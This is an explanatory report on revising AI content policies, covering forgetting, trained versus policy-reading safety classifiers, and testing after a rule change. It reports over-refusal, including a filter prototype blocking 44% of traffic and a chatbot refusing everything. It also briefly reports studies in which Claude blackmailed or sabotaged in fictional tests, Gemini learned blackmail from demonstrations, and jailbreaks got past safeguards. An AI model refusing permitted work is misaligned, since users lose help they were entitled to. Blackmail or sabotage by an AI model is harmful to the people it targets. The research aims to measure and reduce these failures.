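### Protecting other behavior without protecting the old habit

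Training on new material can damage what a model already does well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the PolicyAlign tests, learning from demonstrations cut the math score from 53.4 to 40.4, while distillation raised it slightly. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to distillation's more targeted training. The student model trains on its own responses, so the loss is large only where the policy would change them. But tests of mathematics and knowledge don't measure whether a model still follows its other rules, so a developer has to check that separately.

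Chen and colleagues' survey of continual learning groups the remedies for forgetting into three families. A developer can mix old training data with the new, restrict changes to the parameters that matter for old tasks, or train an added module and leave the original model unchanged. These methods normally treat everything the model has learned as worth keeping, but after a policy revision the developer wants the model to forget some of it, such as its old answer to a question about locks.

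If the developer mixes in old data, it therefore has to leave out the refusals that the revision made wrong. A general limit on change is harder to adjust. Suppose the chatbot gives a partial answer to 1% of padlock questions and refuses the rest, and the developer wants partial answers 90% of the time. The odds have to rise by a factor of 891. Under the earlier formula for the best achievable balance, the partial answer needs a lead in the reward of

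$$\Delta r = \beta \ln 891 \approx 6.8\,\beta$$

With $\beta$ at 0.2, the partial answer needs a lead of about 1.4 points. If the developer raises $\beta$ to 1 to protect the model's other abilities, the partial answer needs a lead of 6.8 points. The penalty preserves the refusals along with the good behavior. TRACE avoids some of this conflict by keeping the model close to its old behavior only on pairs whose labels are still correct.

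An added module protects the original model best, but Chen and colleagues note that this separation weakens the transfer of learning between tasks. The model might then be less likely to apply the new lock rule to related questions.

Old behavior can also survive when the developer removes the examples that seem to teach it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Gemini had picked up from demonstrations written by another model. The traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing some small sets of prompts left these two traits in place, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the responses eliminated both traits.

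This matters when a developer uses its current chatbot to write demonstrations for the next one. Filtering out the refusals about locks may not be enough, because the remaining responses could still pass on a tendency to refuse. Replacing the old demonstrations with responses from a model that already follows the new rule is probably safer. Engels and Nanda don't know exactly which features of the data carry the traits, so a developer can't simply design a better filter.

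### How far a trained rule reaches

A chatbot that learns the lock rule only for the questions in its training set would be of little use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far training carries over to new situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas in which it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different data:

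| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with the right action | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

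Training on the first set of near-copies of the test had little effect, even though every response in it avoided the misbehavior. Responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better. The most efficient data looked least like the test, because it had a user asking for advice about a dilemma instead of Claude facing the dilemma itself. The model trained on this data also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on near-copies had not improved results on audits unrelated to the test.

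The responses in the advice data needed both explanations and careful checking against the written principles. A Claude model reread the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution before rewriting each response. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in ordinary training. This did even worse than just filtering out misbehavior, and they think the preference model was a poor measure of what was appropriate in these situations. A developer that uses an older reward model to choose demonstrations for a revised rule could have the same problem.

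The training setting matters too. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 models used chats in which the model had no tools, such as the ability to send email. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains why Claude misbehaved when acting on its own. The model improved faster when the training chats included tools and more varied instructions, even though it never needed the tools. Similarly, a rule about locks taught only through short questions might fail when the model researches and writes a whole web page about padlocks.

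In further experiments with a smaller Claude model, the improvement from training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a few kinds of data generalized well and training on others didn't. Lindsey's assessment suggests that a method that works for one behavior may not work for another.

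There is also evidence that targeted fixes can work beyond the cases they were developed on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on larger models. But the agents could try many ideas against several public tests of each problem, while a developer that has just rewritten its lock rule has no such tests until someone writes them.

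### Training on the edited case or on its reasons

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one trick. Some rule changes are equally narrow. If a developer decides that refusals should no longer contain an apology, it can train the model on a varied set of refusals without one, and the model doesn't need a broader understanding of apologies to follow the new rule.

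The lock revision depends more on judgment. A model trained only on padlock questions might learn that the word "padlock" calls for a partial answer, and continue to refuse questions about safes or bicycle locks. To teach the reason for the revision, the developer could include explanations that common knowledge about locks is of little help to a burglar, but exact steps for a particular product could be useful. It could also add advice data, such as a conversation in which the editor of a hobby magazine asks how much detail to print about a new padlock, and the model recommends a limit and explains why.

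Anthropic takes a similar approach to its whole constitution. When it published a new version in January 2026, it said that explaining the reasons behind its intentions should make training more likely to instill good values, but warned that Claude's outputs might not always match the document.

Wide generalization can be a problem when a developer wants to edit a specific policy. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. This helps when the aim is better conduct everywhere, but a model that learns "common knowledge does little harm" from the lock revision might also apply it to poisons, where the developer has not changed the rules.

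A developer can limit this by training the model on the reason together with cases that show where it stops applying. Some cases would be lock questions on both sides of the new boundary, and others would cover subjects where the same reasoning sounds plausible but an unchanged rule still requires a refusal. Nobody has tested this combination on a real policy revision, and writing the cases takes extra work even when the edit to the criteria is short. A developer that wants to avoid retraining for every edit can instead build a model that reads the current policy with each request.

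## Models that read the policy each time they are used

A policy-reading model receives the text of the content policy with every input, so the developer can change a rule and have it apply on the next call without relabeling data or retraining the model. But this works only if the model's verdicts depend on the text. If earlier training taught the model to treat a subject as harmful, it may continue to do so even when the policy allows it.

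### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for anyone to download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and some content, such as a user's message or a whole conversation. It writes out its reasoning and then classifies the content under the policy. The same model could apply a gaming forum's policy on posts about cheating or a review site's policy on fake reviews.

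A conventional safety classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it, much as a reward model learns from human comparisons. Because the classifier isn't given the policy itself, the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes.

OpenAI first developed the policy-reading method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, the model labeled content under written policies and received a reward when its label matched a human expert's. The method still depends on human labels, but they teach the model to apply written policies in general rather than one particular boundary. These labels should also stay valid longer than preference pairs. If a training example includes the policy the expert applied, the expert's label remains correct under that policy after the developer adopts a different one.

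OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict under every policy matched the gold set. The table also gives F1 scores on two public datasets. Its figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
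|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The policy training raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%. The test is strict, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. None of these tests checks whether editing a policy changes the verdicts.

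OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and costly to run on everything a platform publishes. The technical report adds that the model's written reasoning may misstate the policy it was given. A developer who reads the reasoning to check an edit should therefore compare it with the policy itself.

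### Filtering content and answering under a policy

gpt-oss-safeguard judges content that a person or another model has written, and OpenAI advises against using it as the chatbot itself. This distinction matters a great deal for a policy revision.

Editing the policy that a filter reads doesn't change how the chatbot behind it answers. Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about locks, and a filter that checks its responses before users see them also blocks explanations of lock picking. If the developer edits the filter's policy to allow these explanations, users will still get refusals, because the chatbot isn't writing any explanations for the filter to let through.

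A stricter rule is easier to enforce with a filter. If the developer forbids a kind of answer that the chatbot now gives, the filter can block it from the next call onward. The forbidden content doesn't reach the user, who sees a standard notice instead of a good alternative.

Loosening a filter also works if only the filter is stopping the chatbot from answering. OpenAI often launches new models with strict policies in Safety Reasoner and adjusts those policies as it learns about the risks in practice. Its main reasoning models learn the safety policies in training, through deliberative alignment, and the filter is an additional layer.

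A filter can also send the chatbot an explanation of each violation so that the chatbot can try again. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with its own policy-reading filter and a small chatbot, Ministral-8B. The chatbot's accuracy on a test of following precise instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other filters didn't help. But most lock-picking refusals wouldn't trigger this process, because a refusal usually breaks no rule. As with TRACE, the developer would first have to add a rule against needless refusals.

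The remaining option is to put the policy in the chatbot's own prompt. In the PolicyAlign experiments, this reduced unsafe responses much less than training did.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the cost of retraining a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules, but the trained classifiers don't read them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model uses the list to write examples of permitted and restricted requests and responses. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team then trains one classifier to check users'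 requests and another to check the chatbot's responses. The second gives a new score after every token, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

When a rule changes, the developer has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This takes less human work than updating a conventional classifier because nobody has to label examples by hand, but the change doesn't take effect on the next call. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a newer open classifier with the same limitation, since its developers settle the written constitution before generating any training data.

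Sharma and colleagues preferred trained classifiers because they could correct weaknesses systematically and run a smaller, specialized model. They compared their classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three filters that prompted the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions and examples. The trained classifiers stopped the most jailbreaks, cutting the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They also added the fewest refusals on ordinary traffic, 0.38 percentage points, and the least compute, 23.7%. These are old models, and newer ones may follow a prompt better. Still, the comparison shows that a developer who chooses a prompted filter for its instant edits may get a less accurate and less efficient defense against determined attackers.

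The same project shows why a developer might want to edit a policy quickly. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. To lower that rate, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained new classifiers. With a filter that reads the policy, the team could have tried the longer list immediately.

### The same image under different policies

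Changing a few words in a policy can change whether a case violates it. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to perform a forbidden operation and fails. The agent has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. A researcher can test whether a model's judgments reflect such differences by keeping the content the same and changing only the policy.

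*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to images. Its test, PolicyShiftBench, combines 265 images with different sets of rules to make 2,000 cases. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in an anatomy lesson, while a family policy forbids it everywhere. Three models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and the team took the majority answer. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts to determine the correct verdict.

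The main measure is the Policy Shift Score. It groups cases that share an image and a type of risk, then forms every pair within the group in which one policy allows the image and the other blocks it. The model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{100}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both verdicts correct}}{\text{all pairs in } g}$$

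$G$ is the set of groups that contain at least one such pair. Suppose two policies allow an anatomical drawing and a third forbids it. A model that always allows the drawing is right under two of the three policies, but it gets neither of the two pairs right, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin for every verdict would score about 25 on average.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score | Time per verdict |
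|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8 | 0.27 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, almost never gave the right verdict under both policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored worse than a coin toss would, which suggests that it often gave an image the same verdict under both policies. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did better but still missed about half of the changes. People who judged a sample of the cases were right 89% of the time. The developers of these general-purpose models have since released stronger ones, so the scores are better evidence of how difficult the task is than of what is possible now.

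PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional training for this task. The most important part of the training uses one image under two policies, and penalizes the model unless it gives a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the policy that blocks the image:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(x,P_{\text{block}}) - s(x,P_{\text{allow}})\,]\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image, $P_{\text{block}}$ and $P_{\text{allow}}$ are the two policies, $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe", and $m$ is the required lead. This term works like the hinge loss that Mu and colleagues use to fit their weights, except that it compares two policies for one image instead of two responses to one prompt. Removing it lowered the model's average F1 score from 76.9 to 59.2.

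PolicyShiftGuard-7B's advantage is smaller on rules it hasn't seen. It was 69.9% accurate on 12 policies that the team kept out of training, compared with 86.3% on familiar ones. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate on those 12, at 78.3%, but PolicyShiftGuard-7B still had the higher Policy Shift Score, 70.4 against 55.9. A developer whose revisions introduce unfamiliar rules might therefore do as well or better with a strong general model, if slower verdicts are acceptable.

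### Deleting and reordering rules

The simplest way to loosen a policy is to delete a rule. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the rules those conversations broke, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". In a second test, they kept every rule but changed the order, which should not affect the verdict.

| Model | Verdict correctly became "safe" after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Verdicts that stayed the same |
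|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B did worst on the deletion test, even though Hoover and colleagues built it to apply any policy a developer supplies. They trained it on conversations labeled under 40,000 policies, along with ordinary safety data. On their own benchmark, its F1 score was 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for the older Llama Guard 3. A high score on a benchmark like this is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow an edit.

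When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard-8B evidently responds to whether it has been given rules, but its verdict often doesn't depend on the particular rule that the conversation breaks. Its training may explain this, because a model can learn a lot from conversations that comply with a policy and others that violate it without ever seeing a violating conversation under a policy that lacks the broken rule.

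The 64% for Qwen3-4B may overstate how well it responds to policy edits. Its F1 score with the full policy was only 26.9, so it already missed many violations, and a model that readily calls things safe has an advantage when "safe" becomes the right answer. The result for the reasoning version is more convincing because it detected violations much better (an F1 score of 55.1) and was still more likely to change its verdict.

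The results on reordering also matter for developers who only add rules. Inserting a new rule at the top of a list moves all the others down, and if position affects the verdicts, this could change decisions on unrelated subjects. Putting new rules at the end avoids some of this risk, but developers still have to check whether other decisions have changed.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer and more complicated policies in *SafePyramid*. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to name every rule the conversation broke. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a stricter standard that applies only in some circumstances, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses a fictional framework with invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it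 already knows about safety. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right set of rules, excluding the few cases it refused to judge.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Reads the whole policy* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
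| *Judges one rule at a time* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

gpt-oss-safeguard-120b failed almost completely on exceptions when it read the whole policy, but it did much better when given one rule at a time. Part of the improvement came from the test itself, which supplied each rule with the context needed to judge it. To get the same benefit, a developer would have to work out which exceptions go with which rules and pay for many more model calls.

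The middle column is the most relevant to the lock revision, which a developer could easily write as a ban with exceptions, such as "Help with lock picking is forbidden, except for general explanations, unless the user has announced a burglary." Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Three complete rules, one each for general questions, named products and stated criminal intent, would probably be safer because the model wouldn't have to combine clauses.

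The fictional frameworks are harder than most real revisions, which use ordinary words. Longer reasoning helped most with the complicated policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its average score, which also counts near misses, by 14.5 points on the fictional frameworks but hardly changed it on the independent rules.

### Newer filters and models

Developers of newer filters have started training on edited policies. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) notes that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt to it. Its developers therefore widened or narrowed existing rules, added exemptions, and relabeled the same content under each version. The trained filter was 74.2% accurate under changed rules, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

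In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most resembles a real software edit. Their small model reviews actions that an AI agent is about to take, such as sending a document or storing data. They edited five kinds of rules, including limits on who may receive data and how long a company may keep it, without retraining the model. They then checked 30 cases in which the edit changed the correct verdict and 30 in which it didn't.

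The model produces two verdicts on each case, and they were wrong on different kinds of cases. The choice between "compliant" and "violation" was right under both versions of the rule in 21 of the 30 changed cases and in all 30 unchanged ones. The choice between "safe" and "unsafe" was right in all 30 changed cases but in only 24 unchanged ones, because the model kept flagging a 14-day storage period that the rules allowed. A developer therefore has to test the verdict its system acts on. In Hu and colleagues' own system, a separate check that doesn't read the edited rule decides whether an action goes ahead, so editing the rule changes the warning the system records but not what it blocks.

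Results on a real platform's policy are more encouraging, although the policy wasn't revised. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and compared the models' verdicts with the team's own labels. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.60, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.41 and Bluesky's existing system scored 0.22. Only 27 of these posts broke the rules, so the exact differences are uncertain. Violations were far more common among posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already flagged, and on those the two models scored 0.83 and 0.79.

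Adding detailed rules to short descriptions of each category roughly halved the number of posts that the models flagged and brought their verdicts closer to people's, so the models were clearly using the text. Each model still gave the same verdict 95% to 96% of the time when the team varied the amount of detail. This is reassuring for a developer that only wants to clarify a policy, but it is little evidence of how models would respond to a change in the rules, because every version described the same rules.

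Llama Guard was again the exception, scoring 0.14 on the random posts while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Like the results for DynaGuard-8B, this suggests that specialized safety training can make a model less responsive to a new policy unless the training includes conflicting policies.

### What reading the policy costs

Reading a long policy takes relatively little time. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 4 the complete Bluesky policy of about 3,000 words, it processed about 49 posts a minute, compared with 61 when it had only 242 words of category descriptions. Giving models examples of past decisions instead of rules worked about as well but made open models more than six times slower.

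Writing out reasoning takes much longer. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took an average of 0.24 seconds per verdict without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. DynaGuard-8B took 1.3 seconds. Developers therefore face a tradeoff, since reasoning made Qwen3-4B better at adapting when a rule was deleted but about 35 times slower.

Li and colleagues designed their own model, LPG-4B, to avoid this choice by doing most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that it doesn't write out as words. It took 0.75 seconds and averaged 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Nearly all of that advantage came from one benchmark. On the other, which included shuffled and deleted rules, LPG-4B scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%.

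SingGuard can give a quick verdict first and reason only when it is unsure. It compares the probabilities of its two possible answers:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p(\text{chosen verdict})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If the confidence is above a threshold that the developer sets, the model stops there. This saves time on easy cases, but after a revision the model may be confident for the wrong reason. For example, a filter that has always treated lock picking as forbidden might reject an explanation with 99% confidence without reasoning about the new rule. The developer can avoid this by requiring full reasoning on subjects that a recent edit affects.

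OpenAI saves time in a different way. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier selects the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. Suppose the classifier takes 0.02 seconds and passes on 5% of content to a model that takes 8.4 seconds. The average is then

$$0.02 + 0.05 \times 8.4 = 0.44 \text{ seconds}$$

although users whose messages get the full review still wait more than eight seconds. OpenAI sometimes runs the review in the background and intervenes afterward if it finds a problem. Even with this shortcut, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches.

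The small classifier also limits which edits take effect immediately. If the developer adds a rule about copying electronic car keys, but the classifier hasn't learned to detect that subject, messages about it won't reach the slower model that reads the policy. The developer then has to retrain the classifier or temporarily send that model more content.

Whether instant edits are worth these costs depends on how often the policy changes. If a policy-reading filter costs $c$ more per check than a trained classifier, and retraining that classifier costs $R$, then reading the policy is cheaper if the developer makes fewer than $R/c$ checks between revisions. Suppose retraining costs $20,000 and each check costs an extra $0.0005, which puts the limit at 40 million checks. A service that makes two million checks a day would reach it in 20 days, so reading the policy would save money if the rules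 changed every week but not if they changed twice a year. This calculation leaves out the harm an outdated classifier could do while it is being retrained, which may matter more than the money.

### Which revisions suit this design

A policy-reading filter is most useful when the developer needs to forbid something quickly and violations are easy to recognize from the content. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, and for risks where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier. It says the approach works best when explaining each verdict matters more than speed.

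The design also suits rules that differ between groups of users, such as OpenAI's restriction on violent roleplay with teenagers. A filter can read a different policy for each age group, so the developer doesn't need separate labels for each group.

Filtering works less well for changes of tone or style. A filter could detect a preachy response, but blocking it wouldn't give the user a better one, and asking the chatbot to try again would delay every conversation in which the problem occurred.

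The lock revision needs both a filter and training. Until the chatbot learns to give partial answers, editing the filter's policy will change little for people who ask about locks. But the policy has to allow those answers before the developer releases the retrained chatbot, or the filter will block them. The filter can also catch full instructions that the chatbot gives by mistake, including instructions for "padlocks of this type" if the policy covers them.

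## Testing a model's behavior after a rule change

A retrained chatbot may explain locks as the revised rule requires but get worse at something the developer didn't mean to change. Checking the grader before and after the rule change can't reveal this, because it tests the reward, not what the chatbot learned from it. The developer therefore has to test the retrained chatbot for both the new behavior and everything that should have stayed the same.

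### Four groups of test cases

| Group | Example for the lock revision | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changed cases | A general question about how locks work | The model hasn't learned the new rule |
| Cases just outside the boundary | The same question from a user who has announced a burglary | The model applies the new rule too widely |
| Unrelated behavior | A request for methods of self-harm, or for feedback on a business plan | Training has damaged another rule |
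| General ability | Arithmetic, coding, factual questions | Training has damaged the model's skills |

Mu and colleagues' internal test set covers the middle two groups well. It has 588 prompts that the model should answer, 565 that call for a hard refusal and 185 that call for a soft refusal, spread roughly evenly over the categories of the content policy. Researchers labeled the prompts by hand, and none appeared in training. A test needs prompts of every kind because a model can do well on a single measure by accident. The team's early chatbot, for example, got a perfect safety score because it refused everything.

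Tests of general ability can miss moderate damage. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the chatbot trained only for helpfulness scored 38.5% and the one trained with rules scored 38.8%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of 3 or 4 points.

### Tests whose expected answers are out of date

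A revision can make a test's expected answers wrong, just as it can make preference labels wrong. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts includes 50 about locks, all with a refusal as the expected answer. The old model refuses all 50 and gets 910 of the other 950 right. The retrained model gives the newly correct answer to 45 of the lock prompts, still refuses the other five, and gets 905 of the remaining prompts right. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

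| | Old expected answers | Revised expected answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 96% | 91% |
| Retrained model | 91% | 95% |

When scored against the old answers, a successful update looks like a five-point loss, and an automatic release check might block it. Comparing the old model's recorded 96% with the new model's 95% would be just as misleading, because the models were scored against different answers. The fair comparison is between the two scores in the right-hand column. The developer has to score the old model again to make this comparison, but can reuse its stored responses.

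Replacing "refuse" with "answer" as a test's expected response isn't always enough. Many safety tests record only whether the model refused. If the model explains one thing about a named padlock and refuses to explain another, a refusal detector could count the response either way. A refusal and a good partial answer would both pass a test that checks only for unsafe content, so that test can't show whether the model has learned the new rule. The developer has to add the partial answer as an expected response type, with its own criteria.

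Public benchmarks need the same attention, because their creators had a different policy in mind. When Mu and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, they dropped 52 prompts that fell outside their content policy. It is safest to make such changes before seeing any results, because a developer that revises expected answers afterward can explain away a real failure as an outdated test.

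### Grading the test with the training grader

If the developer scores the test with the same grader that applied the revised rule in training, the grader will repeat its mistakes. In an earlier invented example, a grader caught full instructions for "padlocks of this type" in only 5 of 20 cases. If training raised the true share of such answers from 1% to 30%, that grader would flag 0.25% of answers before training and 7.5% after. The second figure would probably be even lower, because training favors the wordings that the grader misses.

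Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic tests could share errors with the reward, and they took several precautions. The training reward uses the grader's probabilities directly, but for the tests the team converted each probability to a yes or no, using the cutoff that worked best on the gold set, and left out the fitted weights. The tests could therefore reveal bad behavior caused by a badly fitted weight, but they could still miss a misreading by the grader, because they relied on the same propositions as the reward.

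The team's best protection was the blind human evaluation in the main experiment, which covered 353 prompts. The reviewers read the three chatbots' responses in random order and decided what type of response each one was. Set beside the automatic results on the internal prompts, their judgments were:

| Chatbot's training | No unsafe content, people | No unsafe content, automatic | Allowed requests not refused, people | Allowed requests not refused, automatic |
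|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 87.0% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 99.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The human and automatic tests used different prompts, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the chatbots rank in the same order in both tests on both measures. If shared errors had distorted the automatic test, they should have raised the score of the chatbot trained with the rules. But it trails the chatbot trained on human data on safety by 5.1 points in the automatic test and by only 2.7 in the human test.

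The human evaluation has limits too. Reviewers may recognize a chatbot that has learned a standard form of refusal, even without seeing its name. They also knew the policy extremely well, so their labels are accurate, but they may overlook wording that an outsider would misread.

A second grader from another developer helps where its mistakes differ from the training grader's. But an outside safety classifier such as Llama Guard 2 was trained on its own policy, so after the lock revision it may flag partial answers that are now correct. It is better to give the revised criteria to a different general-purpose model and check that model against the gold set too.

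### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose 2% of the old model's responses break a rule, and the developer wants to know if retraining has raised the rate to 3%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per model version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two violation rates. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%, and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, known as 80% power. The sum of the two, squared, is about 7.85, so

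$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}820$$

The developer therefore needs about 3,800 prompts for each version. With 353 prompts, the number in the human evaluation, we would expect about seven violations from one version and eleven from the other, and the test would detect that difference only about 13% of the time. A test of that size can reliably detect only a much larger change, such as a rise from 2% to about 6%.

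Sampling several responses to each prompt is less informative than testing more prompts, because a model that mishandles a request once is likely to mishandle it again. The WildChat test that Mu and colleagues ran had 3,950 responses, five for each of 790 prompts. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, those responses would provide only as much information as about 1,300 independent ones.

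Testing only the prompts that a rule change is likely to affect reduces the number needed. If one test prompt in 20 concerns locks, and violations on those prompts rise from 2% to 22% while nothing else changes, the overall rate rises to only 3%, and the developer needs about 3,800 prompts to detect the change. If it tests lock prompts alone, the same formula gives about 40. The formula is rough for such small samples, but the difference is large enough to justify a separate score for each group of cases. The developer still needs the large sample to detect damage it didn't anticipate.

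### Counting the answers that change

The developer can learn more from the same prompts by giving them to both versions and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose a set of 2,000 prompts, all scored under the revised rules, gives these invented results:

| Test cases | Prompts | Old model right | New model right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General lock questions | 200 | 10 | 180 | 172 | 2 |
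| Named padlocks | 200 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Announced burglaries | 200 | 200 | 191 | 0 | 9 |
| Other dangerous requests | 400 | 392 | 388 | 6 | 10 |
| Unrelated tasks | 1,000 | 900 | 902 | 41 | 39 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,502 | 1,811 | 369 | 60 |

Average accuracy rises from 75.1% to 90.6%, but the new model helps nine people who say they plan to commit a burglary, and the old model helped none of them. If the two versions were equally good on those requests, a nine-to-zero split in either direction would occur about 0.4% of the time. The average for unrelated tasks barely changes, but 80 individual answers do. Some of those changes are random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and running the old model twice shows how many random changes to expect.

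Matching the answers can also reduce the sample size. When both versions answer the same prompts, the approximate number is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times d}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of prompts on which the verdict changes in either direction. If 1.1% of answers go from right to wrong and 0.1% go the other way, $d$ is 1.2%, and about 940 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 3%. If the shares are 2.5% and 1.5%, the rise is the same but the developer needs about 3,140, because the extra changes in both directions make the result noisier.

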